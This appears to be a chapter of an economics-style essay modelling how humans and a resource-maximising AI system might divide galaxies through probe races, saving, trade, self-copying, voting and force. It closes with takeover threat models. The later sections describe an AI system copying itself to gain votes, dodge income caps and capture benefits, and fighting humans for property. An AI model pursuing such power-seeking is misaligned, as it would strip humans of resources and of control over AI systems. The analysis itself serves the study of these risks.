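Matter is unevenly distributed in space. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light years thick, so settlers soon reach its top and bottom and can then spread only sideways. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that settlers on a surface can multiply at most with the square of time t, which lowers the growth rate to 2/t. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, note that reaching the far side of the galaxy takes at least 60,000 years. A gap of about a million light years separates the Milky Way's small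 satellite galaxies from Andromeda, and growth would nearly stop while probes crossed it.

Getting more value from the same matter would not restore steady exponential growth. Sandberg and Manheim imagine turning all the mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10^40 people, each of whom produces $1 million a year for the next 100,000 years. That would be a return of 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each of those people produced as much as the whole world does now, the return would rise only to 0.1% a year.

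### Why reinvestment gains so little

During exponential growth, the saver pulls ahead because each machine it builds can build more machines. At the frontier, extra machines need unoccupied space. In Vallstrom's example of colonies along a line, only one of a colony's offspring will be useful on average, however many it produces, because the places behind it are already occupied.

Spending the extra wealth on faster probes instead would gain an owner little. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy, as calculated earlier, and enlarges the sphere by less than 3%.

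An owner also doesn't have to be rich to launch probes to other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), the most energy-intensive plan sends two fusion-powered probes towards each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself on arrival. Launching them all would take about six hours of the Sun's output, so an owner with 1% of that output could launch them in about 25 days.

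The 30-gram mass for the machine is a guess based on seeds and acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit. Launching machines of that mass would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, and an owner with 1% of that output would need more than a million years.

Once every owner can afford a launch, what each one gets depends mainly on when its probes leave, how fast they fly and which way they go.

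### When the parties take separate directions

Suppose humans and the AI system divide the sky, with humans taking 99% of the directions and the AI system 1%. Each sends probes only into its own part. If the humans' probes average 0.98 of light speed and the AI system's average 0.99, the humans have always travelled 0.98/0.99 as far. The volume they hold in each direction is therefore

(0.98/0.99)³ ≈ 0.97

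times what it would be at the AI system's speed. The odds fall from 99 to 96 and stay there, which leaves humans with just under 99%. If their wealth had instead grown at 0.98/0.99 of the AI system's rate in an exponential economy, their share would have kept falling towards zero.

Leaving late matters less over time. If one party leaves 100 years after the other at the same speed, the later party holds 73% as much per direction as the earlier one in year 1,000, 97% in year 10,000 and 99.97% in year 1 million.

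A large difference in speed still matters, because the volume that probes can claim grows with the cube of their speed. Over equal shares of the sky, probes that fly half as fast claim an eighth as much volume, and probes that fly a tenth as fast claim a thousandth as much.

These ratios assume that probes keep their speed. A probe that coasts between galaxies slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, because space is expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how many galaxies coasting probes could reach.

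| Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 0.99 | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

Probes launched at half the speed of light reach less than 3% as many galaxies as those launched at 0.99 times the speed of light. For probes launched at 0.98 rather than 0.99, the same equations give about 83% instead of 97%. At that ratio, humans with 99% of the sky would still end up with 98.8% of the galaxies. Slow probes can make up much of the difference by stopping to accelerate again. Sandberg reports that a stop every billion years would let a probe launched at half the speed of light go 86% farther and reach more than six times as many galaxies.

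### When they share the same directions

If both parties aim at the same stars and the first to arrive keeps each one, a small difference in speed can decide who gets nearly all of them. Suppose the humans' probes leave 10 years early at 0.98 of light speed and the AI system's follow at 0.99. The faster probes catch up after about 970 light years, and every star beyond that point goes to the AI system. The humans keep a ball of space surrounded by the AI system's territory. A million years after launch, the ball is about a billionth of the volume that the two parties have reached, and humans can enlarge it only if the AI system gives or sells them territory.

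The distance at which a later, faster probe catches up comes from a formula in Sandberg's report. A probe that leaves d years later, at speed v₂ instead of v₁, arrives first at any target farther away than L, where

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) = d

with speeds as fractions of light speed and L in light years. At 0.98 against 0.99, each year of head start protects only 97 light years. For a target a billion light years away, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Nearby stars therefore go to whoever leaves first, and distant galaxies to whoever flies fastest.

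An owner that expects to build better probes soon may do best to wait, but a poorer party that relies on secrecy may prefer to launch early. If both parties' probes already travel at the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, those launched later can never overtake those launched earlier.

### The edge of the reachable universe

Growth into space has an outer limit, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we can still influence. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4.13 billion galaxies is lower mainly because they count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast.

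The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume changes three times as fast, in proportion, as its radius, so the yearly loss is

3 / 16.5 billion

or about one part in 5 billion. This is around three galaxies a year. Ord estimates what longer delays would cost.

| Delay before leaving | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
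| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 |

The fractions are similar for any constant speed above about 2% of light speed. An owner that spent a million years gathering energy for its launch would therefore lose only 0.02% of its galaxies, if nobody else had taken them. According to Ord, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises our chance of surviving to the launch date by one part in 5 billion.

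These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combines a large survey of galaxies with other observations and finds a deviation from that model of about three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 370 times. Ord points out that a moderate change in dark energy would still leave a finite number of galaxies within reach, as long as the expansion kept accelerating.

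*Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) mentions theories that would matter more, in which the expansion slows down or even reverses. If the expansion stopped accelerating for good but never reversed, probes could eventually reach any galaxy, and Shulman's Locusts would have time to win. If the universe collapsed instead, the race would have to end before the collapse.

### The share held at launch

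Suppose the first probes leave after ten doublings of the economy, and the parties divide the sky that day in proportion to their wealth. Humans who consume half their income get 27% of the sky, as in the galaxy auction described earlier.

If the humans' consumption also slows their probes from 0.99 to 0.98 of light speed, their share settles at about 26%. The sphere doubles 20 times between year 100 and year 10,000 (see the table of growth rates). If reinvestment had driven those doublings, as it drove the first ten, the humans' share would have fallen to 0.03%. Saving before the launch can therefore matter far more than saving afterwards.

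Without an agreement to divide the sky, the share of wealth at launch could matter even more, because the richer party can win Sandberg's race outright. Humans with a c of 0.5 lose their majority of wealth at about the eighth doubling of the economy, so they would need to launch before then.

The erosion window lasts many more years once owners have to travel to new resources. An economy growing at 3% a year would be using the Sun's whole output in about a thousand years. Ord estimates that probes flying at a constant speed would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within their range and 60 billion to reach 90%. Owners could keep gaining unclaimed galaxies all that time, unless someone had already issued titles to them. But if they expanded in separate directions, differences in saving would hardly affect how many each gained.

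This conclusion requires only that the spender save enough to launch probes and maintain their speed. A party that consumed all its income and never sent probes would have only what it already owned.

### Growth inside each new system

Each newly settled system can still grow exponentially for a time. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of collectors, and the power from each set helps to build the next. Taking Mercury apart lasts 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four. By the end, the collectors cover about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, so their area has doubled about 55 times.

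If a star system has one owner, this growth affects how soon the owner can use the system but not who owns it. If two parties settle it together, the share formula applies again. Suppose humans own 99% of the first panels, the AI owns 1%, and humans consume a tenth of their income. By the time the panels surround the star, humans would own about 60% of them.

Local growth also matters if each colony has to fill its system before sending probes onwards. Humans who consumed half their income would take about 62 years to fill a system instead of 31. The next table compares them with the AI system if each has half the sky and all probes fly at 0.99 of light speed.

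| Distance of each trip | Humans' average speed | AI system's average speed | Humans' holdings relative to the AI system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 0.61 | 0.76 | 53% |
| 10,000 light years | 0.984 | 0.987 | 99% |
| 1 million light years | 0.98994 | 0.98997 | 99.99% |

The short hops of Hanson's colonists are closer to the first row, and the direct flights that Armstrong and Sandberg plan are closer to the last.

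Local growth can also help a poorer party overtake a richer one. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a star 200 light years away. The richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group's probes would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. It must gather resources for at least 7 years and at most about 40. Sandberg and Armstrong estimated that putting a new system to use takes about 40 years. That delay would leave too little time in this race but would hardly matter over millions of light years. The richer group could also prevent the poorer one from overtaking it by claiming the nearby stars first.

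How much local growth matters therefore depends mostly on how far probes can fly in one trip and how quickly they can put a system to use. To estimate their range, we need to know how much large dust lies between the stars. Sandberg estimates that a probe crossing the Milky Way would likely hit a grain 7,000 to 20 million times as wide as the typical grain it meets over the distance from Earth to the Sun, depending on how grain sizes are distributed. Experiments with factories that build most of their own parts would help us estimate how quickly probes could put a system to use.

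## What saving earns when nothing is left to claim

Once machines have filled every star system within reach, an owner can save only by buying assets from other owners, so total net saving is zero.

Once nothing is left to claim, humans lose share only if they sell assets, and they need to sell only if they consume more than their income. Humans who consumed half their income would want to buy assets, just like the AI system. If both wanted to buy and neither wanted to sell, asset prices would rise until one of them decided to sell. Whether shares stay fixed depends on how owners respond to those prices.

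### Two owners and a hundred trees

Economists study this situation with an imaginary asset called a Lucas tree, after Robert Lucas. In the simplest version, a tree bears the same amount of fruit every year, nobody can plant another tree, and the fruit can't be stored. A tree could represent a galaxy in full use, with the fruit as its yearly output.

Suppose there are 100 trees, each of which bears 1 unit of fruit a year. Humans own 99 and the AI system owns 1. Humans have a time preference of 2% a year and the AI system, which here consumes a little, has one of 1%. If θ is 1 for both, each consumes a fraction of its wealth equal to its time preference. Let p be the price of a tree, measured in fruit. The two parties together must eat exactly what the trees bear, so

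0.02 × 99p + 0.01 × 1p = 100

and p is about 50.25. Humans want to eat 99.5 units but harvest only 99. They get the other half unit by selling the AI system a hundredth of a tree. The AI system eats half of its harvest and pays with the rest.

Both parties are following the wealth rule, so the return on a tree again cancels out and only the difference between their spending rates matters:

odds = 99 × e^(−dt)

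where d is the difference in time preference and t is the number of years. The parties are level when dt equals ln(99), or about 4.6. At a difference of 1%, that takes about 460 years.

| Years after saturation | Humans' trees | Price of a tree | Fruit humans eat each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 50.3 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 50.7 | 98.7 |
| 300 | 83.1 | 54.6 | 90.8 |
| 460 | 50 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
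| 700 | 8.3 | 92.4 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 99.6 | 0.9 |

Humans who never sold a tree would eat 99 units every year. The humans in the table eat up to half a unit more than that each year for the first 69 years, and less than that afterward. They sell trees because they value early fruit more than later fruit.

The decline continues with time even without growth. Many stars will shine for billions of years, so even a tiny difference in time preference can add up. If the difference were one part in a billion a year, the parties would draw level after 4.6 billion years. A higher θ slows the decline but does not stop it. With a θ of 2 for both, the ratio of their consumption falls half as fast.

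The saver in the main example consumes nothing. If humans had a time preference of 1% and the AI system had none, the odds would again fall by 1% a year, but humans would eat all 100 units of fruit every year. The AI system would trade them its whole harvest for trees. After 460 years humans would own only half the trees but still eat all the fruit. They would notice their loss when the AI system stopped selling fruit and put its trees to some other use. It would need to have such a use in mind, because otherwise it would be paying an ever-rising price for trees it never used.

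### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

The idea that patience alone decides who owns everything dates back to Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. He assumed that every family could reach "bliss", the greatest satisfaction possible, on some finite income, and that nobody could survive below a subsistence income.

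Families whose time preference is below the interest rate keep raising their spending until they reach bliss, while those whose time preference is above it keep cutting theirs until they reach subsistence. The economy can reach equilibrium only when every family is at one of these two levels. Ramsey described the result as a society of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". If bliss requires 10 units of income, subsistence requires 1, and 100 families share 370 units, then 30 families are at bliss and 70 are at subsistence.

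Ramsey's thrifty families stop raising their spending once they reach bliss. An AI system that wants as much influence as possible has no such stopping point, so it would keep buying.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture in which time passes in separate periods. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Hayashi (2020) notes that this happens regardless of each household's earnings and starting capital.

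The result depends on whether households can borrow against their future wages. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains that in this kind of model they cannot. An impatient household can sell its last machine, but it always keeps its wages. Ramsey's own account allowed for debt. In it, people who discount the future faster than the interest rate use up their capital and then borrow until their income after interest is only just enough to live on.

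Wages therefore protect the impatient household in Becker's model. Humans who earned no wages after saturation would lack that protection. In the table, their consumption falls below 1% of the harvest after 1,000 years and keeps falling.

The proof also assumes that no household is large enough to influence prices. A single AI system buying from billions of humans would be. It might buy slowly to keep trees cheap, and then 460 years would be an underestimate.

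Blume and Easley (2006) proved a similar result in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* for the betting markets described earlier, where accurate beliefs matter as well as patience. In a later survey, they assume that total output always stays between two fixed limits, which fits an economy after saturation.

In a growing economy, θ matters too. An owner's consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ, so to keep pace with an economy growing at a rate g it needs a return of

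r = ρ + θg

The owner who needs the lower return eventually holds nearly all the wealth. Suppose g is 2%, humans have a ρ of 2% and a θ of 1, and the AI system has a ρ of 1% and a θ of 1.5. Both need a return of 4%, so neither displaces the other. Branger, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2016) call this kind of balance a knife-edge condition. It disappears when growth stops, because θg is then zero. Humans then need 2% and the AI system needs 1%, so humans' lower θ no longer offsets their impatience.

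Spenders could still make up for their impatience by forecasting better. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) finds that an investor's survival depends on attitude to risk as well as patience and accuracy of belief. By Blume and Easley's measure, if an AI system bet once a year on a fair coin and believed it landed heads 57% of the time, the error would cancel about as much advantage as it gained from being 1% more patient. An AI system seems unlikely to repeat this mistake for centuries. Blume and Easley warn that their result can fail when traders cannot bet on every outcome.

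### When shares freeze

Shares stay fixed if humans live on their yield, eating the fruit from their 99 trees every year and never selling a tree.

But living slightly beyond the yield is dangerous. Suppose humans ate 99.5 units every year and the price of a tree stayed at 50. In the first year they would sell a hundredth of a tree to cover the shortfall. Each sale would make the next year's harvest slightly smaller and the shortfall slightly larger, and they would sell their last tree after about 265 years.

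Of the three spending rules considered earlier, the income rule keeps shares fixed as long as humans consume no more than their income. The fixed-amount rule also does so if the amount is no more than the yield. Under the wealth rule, humans sell trees whenever the fraction of wealth they consume exceeds the yield on a tree. In the example it always does, because a tree yields 1.99% of its price at the start and the AI system's buying pushes the yield down towards 1%.

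Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to cap the rate at which people spend, to stop them from permanently using up the assets that they and their heirs will have to live on. With a hundred trees, the natural maximum would be the yield. The rule would have to exclude capital gains from income, since otherwise humans could sell trees whenever the price rose and count the proceeds as income.

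Shares also stay fixed if humans cannot sell. Governments have restricted sales before. Under a fee tail, land passed down a family and the current holder could not sell it outright. Trammell and Patel mention that most of the Western world abolished fee tails one or two centuries ago. The ban on selling galaxies described earlier would have to last far longer than fee tails did.

In the remaining case, both parties are equally patient. If they have the same time preference, the same θ and the same beliefs, neither wants to sell to the other at the market price. The match has to be exact, but only some humans need to be this patient. Suppose a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who discount the future at the same rate as the AI system. The other humans gradually sell their trees to both groups of patient buyers. The patient humans start with 9.9 trees to the AI system's 1, and this ratio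 never changes, so humans as a whole end up with about 91% of the trees. Humans kept the same share by putting a tenth of their wealth into a long-run pot, but here most people would own nothing.

New arrivals might also prevent complete concentration. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that people keep entering with no wealth. It can settle into a state in which less patient people still own some capital. That outcome would be harder to reach after saturation, when newcomers might have no wages to save and could not build anything new.

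### Energy that can be used only once

Unlike a tree that bears fruit forever, a store of energy is gone once its owner has used it. Suppose humans own 99 units of stored energy and the AI system owns 1, and none of it leaks away. Each year, humans use 2% of what they have left and the AI system uses 1%. They have no reason to trade, because either can save its own energy for the next year by not using it.

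| Years | Humans' energy left | AI system's energy left | Humans' share of what is left | Humans' share of all energy used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 | 0.37 | 97% | 99.3% |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 83% | 99.0% |
| 460 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.00005 | 0.4% | 99.0% |

The humans' share of the remaining energy falls exactly as their share of the trees did. A statistician measuring wealth would report that they had lost almost everything, even though nobody has taken or bought any of their energy. They will use 99 units in total and the AI system will use 1, so their share of all the energy ever used is 99% whether they use it quickly or slowly. By the time the humans and the AI system have equal amounts left, 99.98% of the energy is gone.

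Whether a star is mainly a source of income or a store of energy depends on technology. Any light its owner fails to collect is lost. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) report in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiated energy over its lifetime. An owner who could convert the rest of the mass into energy would have a store nearly 1,500 times as large as all the light the star ever produced. If such conversion is possible, most of the wealth in a galaxy is stored energy, and an impatient owner could use its own store instead of selling galaxies to a patient one.

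### Waiting for a colder universe

The calculation with stored energy assumes that a unit of energy is worth the same whenever someone uses it. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it could be worth far more later. To explain why astronomers see no aliens, they suggested that advanced civilisations might be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. The universe is still too warm for efficient computing, so these civilisations would claim their resources early and then wait for it to cool.

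The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln(2)

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. At a tenth of the temperature, the same energy erases ten times as many bits. Computers can avoid most erasures by running every step reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

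The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature some 10^30 times lower. A civilisation could then do more computing by converting the mass of the Earth alone into energy than it could by burning the whole observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues expect the practical gain to be smaller, because after about 270 billion years further cooling would no longer make errors rarer. A civilisation might reasonably start computing then, when the same energy would do about 300 million times as much computing as it does today.

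Using energy slowly also helps, because a computer that uses less power heats itself less. By one calculation, the total number of bit erasures a fixed store of energy allows rises as power P falls, in proportion to P^(−1/4), so a civilisation that used its energy 10,000 times more slowly would get ten times as much computing out of it.

In that case, if humans used their 99 units today and the AI system saved its 1 unit for 270 billion years, the AI system would do about 3 million times as much computing as humans did. If humans used nine tenths of their units now and saved the rest, they would do about 91% of all later computing.

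Hardly anyone would wait for this gain. A factor of 300 million over 270 billion years is a return of about 7 billionths of a percent a year, and anyone who discounts the future faster than that would rather spend now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation could switch itself off, or slow its thinking, so that the wait felt like an instant. It might then discount the future only by the time it experienced. They also assume a sleeping civilisation can keep its property safe from others.

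### The reply to the aestivation hypothesis

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that nobody needs to wait. They say Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must send its waste entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation, when it could instead transfer that entropy to other matter.

An owner with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine on the heat that flows between them. The engine powers the erasure of bits, and the disorder goes into the cold rock, until both rocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits the owner can erase depends only on how far the rocks were from that state at the start, measured in bits of "negentropy", or order. Each bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The temperature of the sky does not affect this number, so the owner gains nothing by waiting for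 the sky to cool.

Waiting starts to pay only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has evened out every difference in temperature within it. It can then exploit the difference between its own warm matter and the colder sky. For an owner whose matter is R times as warm as the sky, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

R − 1 − ln(R)

Suppose the matter is at 300 kelvin and the sky is at 3, so R is 100. An owner who uses the matter at once gets about 94 units of erasure, which leaves the matter as cold as the sky. Using each small drop in the sky's temperature after that adds almost nothing, because the matter never becomes much warmer than the sky. An owner who waits until the sky is at 0.03 kelvin gets about 9,990 units, or 106 times as many.

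Even at that stage, Bennett and colleagues think a civilisation could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and treating it as another cold rock. This would give it another reason to gather matter, even matter with no other use. They add that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might remove the incentive to wait.

The reply is persuasive about the sequence in which an owner should use its resources, because it describes a process that loses nothing and works today. If it is right, impatience does humans much less harm than the figure of 3 million would imply. They could use the physical order in their galaxies now, store the waste in their own matter, and still get the later gain from the cold sky. They would lose that gain if they let their waste heat escape into space, as nearly every machine does today, or if they were too impatient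 to wait when waiting would bring a benefit.

### What would decide between freezing and slow sale

The answer may depend partly on physics. If owners can turn most of a star's mass into useful energy and store it safely, humans could consume early without selling anything. If owners can use only starlight, the impatient ones have to trade, as they did with the trees.

The rest depends on how owners behave. If humans sold, on net, one in a million of their galaxies each year, they would lose half of them in about 700,000 years. A rule against selling would need almost no exceptions, and every later government would have to keep it, even when it was inconvenient.

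In the tree example, the price of a tree almost doubles while its harvest stays the same. Economists could study how people respond to such gains by looking at owners of land or other assets that nobody can reproduce. They could apply the test of heirs suggested earlier to those whose land has risen in price faster than its rent, and check whether they sell some of it to spend more. Those who kept living on the rent would be behaving as frozen shares require. Records covering several generations would be best, since one heir who sells can undo the restraint of all the others.

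## Whether copying and force move shares after saturation

Owners who never sell anything can still lose property to someone who outvotes them or takes it by force. An AI system can prepare for both in an unusual way, by copying itself.

### More heads from the same holdings

Suppose growth has ended, eight billion humans receive 90% of the world's income, and a single AI agent receives the other 10%. If the agent and each of its copies make one new copy a day, there will be about 8.6 billion agents after 33 days. A human population growing by 2% a year would take more than 1,100 years to multiply by the same factor.

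The copies then make up 52% of the population. But if they live on their maker's holdings, they still receive only 10% of income between them. After ten more doublings they make up 99.9% of the population and still receive 10% of income, so the average human receives about 9,900 times as much as the average copy. The same happens in human families. Trammell and Patel point out that parents who have more children leave each of them a smaller inheritance, and therefore less income from capital.

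A copy can add to its maker's share while it earns more than it costs to run. Making one is then a form of reinvestment, like building a profitable machine. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, draw on Hanson's work on economies of copied minds to describe how wages could later fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running, as natural resources become scarce. This would happen if makers kept adding minds until a new one earned only what it cost. Humans might be unable to live on such a wage, and another copy would add nothing to its maker's net income.

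The headcount also depends on how an owner divides up its computers. Hanson argues that doubling a digital mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. If that held at high enough speeds, the same computers could run either a thousand minds at human speed or one mind a thousand times as fast. Shulman and Bostrom add that an exact copy might be the same person running twice rather than a new one.

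Copying therefore changes shares of resources only if numbers bring votes, benefits or military strength.

### Votes and benefits by head

If every digital mind had a vote, the copies would have a majority after 33 doublings. Shulman and Bostrom note that this majority would control transfer payments and the system of property rights. It could vote to divide all income equally, which would raise the copies' share from 10% to 52%. After 43 doublings, the same vote would give them 99.9%.

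Humans could respond by making their own loyal digital voters. With nine times the AI system's income, they could support nine times as many. If both sides spent the same fraction of their income on voters, each side's share of votes would roughly match its share of wealth, but both would have spent heavily. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

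Benefits paid per head can move resources even if the copies cannot vote. Suppose the world earns $100 trillion a year and taxes all income at 20% to pay every human and every copy the same basic income.

| Doublings of the AI agent | Copies' share of population | Yearly benefit per head | AI system's share of income after tax and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | $2,500 | 8% |
| 33 | 52% | $1,200 | 18% |
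| 43 | 99.9% | $2.27 | 28% |

For a tax rate τ, the AI system's share approaches

0.1 + 0.9τ

as the copies multiply. At a 20% tax the limit is 28%, and at a 50% tax it is 55%. The benefit that each human receives keeps falling towards zero. A world ten thousand times richer would delay this by only about 13 doublings.

Paying people according to need could favour the copies even more, because digital minds may be much cheaper to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

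### Capping inequality

Trammell and Patel think that if governments permanently limited the ratio between the highest income and the median, the future could belong to those with the highest birthrates. At present, having more children leaves parents less to spend on each child's education, which lowers the child's wages. Having a large family would be much less of a financial disadvantage once inequality was capped and few people lived on wages.

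A cap on income would reward copying in the same way. Suppose governments cap incomes at 100 times the median, and all humans receive equal amounts. A single AI agent with 10% of world income would receive almost 900 million times as much as a human, so the cap would take nearly all of its income. But if the agent first doubled 24 times, each copy would receive only about 53 times as much as a human, and the AI system could keep its whole 10%.

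If copying continued, the median person would be a copy after 33 doublings. By the 37th, each human would receive more than 100 times as much as a copy, and the cap would require humans to give up income. After 43 doublings, it would allow humans at most about 8% of world income.

Trammell and Patel also suggest subsidising small inheritances, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus". If new copies qualified for the bonus, most of the money would go to whoever could make copies most cheaply.

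### Rules for minds that can copy themselves

Shulman and Bostrom ask what governments would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect limits on reproduction, since a few people could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. They argue that rules we would accept for humans with this ability may also be acceptable for digital minds, and they give three examples:

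- Prospective parents could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs.
- Governments could issue a limited number of reproduction permits.
- Anyone who made duplicates of themselves could have to share their voting power with them.

If an AI system's copies shared one vote, making 8.6 billion of them would gain it nothing in an election. A bond does less to protect a universal benefit, because people receive the benefit whether or not they need it. Lawmakers would also have to exclude copies whose bonds already supported them.

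*Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"* raises the objection that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might benefit more from resources than any human could, or a great many ordinary ones might together outweigh humans. Limits on copying address only the second possibility.

Someone would have to keep these rules in force when most of the population could gain by repealing them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They consider whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences this way. Unlike human parents, programmers may have no natural default, so they have to choose some preferences for the minds they build.

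Another critic doubts that such arrangements would last. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* compares Bostrom and Shulman's list to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The critic expects that the Declaration's basic categories will not survive an intelligence explosion.

The arrangement Shulman and Bostrom want to protect might leave humans with a very small share. They argue that if humans received 0.01% of resources and digital minds the rest, most humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because total wealth would be so large. In a later list, they tentatively argue for giving present-day humanity about 10%, but someone who wanted as many galaxies as possible would not be satisfied with either share.

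### A simple contest

If the AI system cannot change the law, it might use force. A ban on selling galaxies could make this more likely, because a system that consumes nothing and cannot buy assets has little to spend its income on besides force.

Assume, as in the earlier contest for a second galaxy, that each side wins in proportion to what it spends:

rival's share of contested property = rival's spending / (rival's spending + humans' spending)

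Suppose humans spend 5% of their 90 units of income on force, and the rival spends 60% of its 10 units. Humans spend 4.5 units and the rival spends 6, so the rival takes

6 / (6 + 4.5) ≈ 57%

of what they are fighting over. Its share of all property depends on how much property force can reach. If all property is contested, the rival's share rises from 10% to 57%. If only a tenth is contested, and the two sides own that tenth in the same proportions as the rest, its share rises to about 15%.

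Small losses can also add up. If 1% of all property becomes contested each year and both sides keep spending the same fractions of their income, their shares become equal after about 79 years. Voluntary sales to a buyer whose time preference was one percentage point lower would take about 220 years to equalize them.

Humans could do much better by spending more. Matching the rival's 6 units would take 6.7% of their income, but keeping their full 90% of contested property would take 60%, the same fraction of income as the rival spends. If the prize were one year of world income, humans would do best to spend about 18.5 units, or 21% of their income, and would keep 76% of the prize. It would be worth spending more to defend property that yields income every year. But each person would gain only a tiny part of what their own spending protected, so humans would probably need a tax to pay for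 enough defence.

Copying could give the rival more military power for the same spending. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups of digital minds that share one goal and are willing to die for it. Punishing individual members would not deter such a group, which could accept casualties that would make a human army retreat, as long as the group itself could recover.

### What the contest leaves out

This model gives no advantage to the defender. If humans own all the contested property and each unit they spend on defence counts as three, their 4.5 units count as 13.5, and the rival takes 31% instead of 57%. If each unit counts as ten, the rival takes 12%.

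The calculation also leaves out war damage. If all property is contested and fighting destroys half of it, the rival ends up with 29 units instead of 57, still almost three times what it started with. The war would have to destroy about 82% of all property before the rival finished poorer than it began. Digital economies might suffer less damage than human ones. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its output.

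The two sides might avoid fighting. Assadi describes war as usually a failure of bargaining, since both sides would save lives and property if they could agree on the likely result and divide things to match. Humans who expected to lose 57% of everything in a war might therefore hand over that share without a fight. As a peaceful example of such pressure, Trammell and Patel mention that in 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America.

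One settlement might lead to another demand, because it leaves the stronger side with more to fight with. If both sides kept spending the same fractions of income, the rival could claim 94% in the second round and 99.5% in the third. Assadi calls this a commitment problem. He cites a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance as security for keeping it, and he thinks peace treaties could work the same way. A deposit would restrain the rival only if it could not seize the deposit too.

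Wealth might make both sides less willing to fight. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity increases what a robber can gain but also makes people more satisfied with what they have. Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger for humans, because each extra dollar soon adds little to their satisfaction. That effect would not restrain an AI system that valued its millionth galaxy as much as its first.

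### Whether a majority can protect itself

The contest model supports Christiano's point that a majority could stop a minority instead of copying it, if humans act early. When humans have 99% of income and the rival has 1%, the rival takes only 11% of contested property at the same rates of spending, instead of 57%. Wei Dai commented on Christiano's post that if humans cannot make strategy-stealing work, they might do better to prevent unaligned AI systems from arising, perhaps by coordinating the world's governments.

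People who legally own most of the wealth might not control it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run factories, data centres and investment firms, write most code and would fight any war. He thinks AI systems could probably take over in such a world. If a third of the humans' forces joined the rival in the contest, the rival would take 71% of the contested property.

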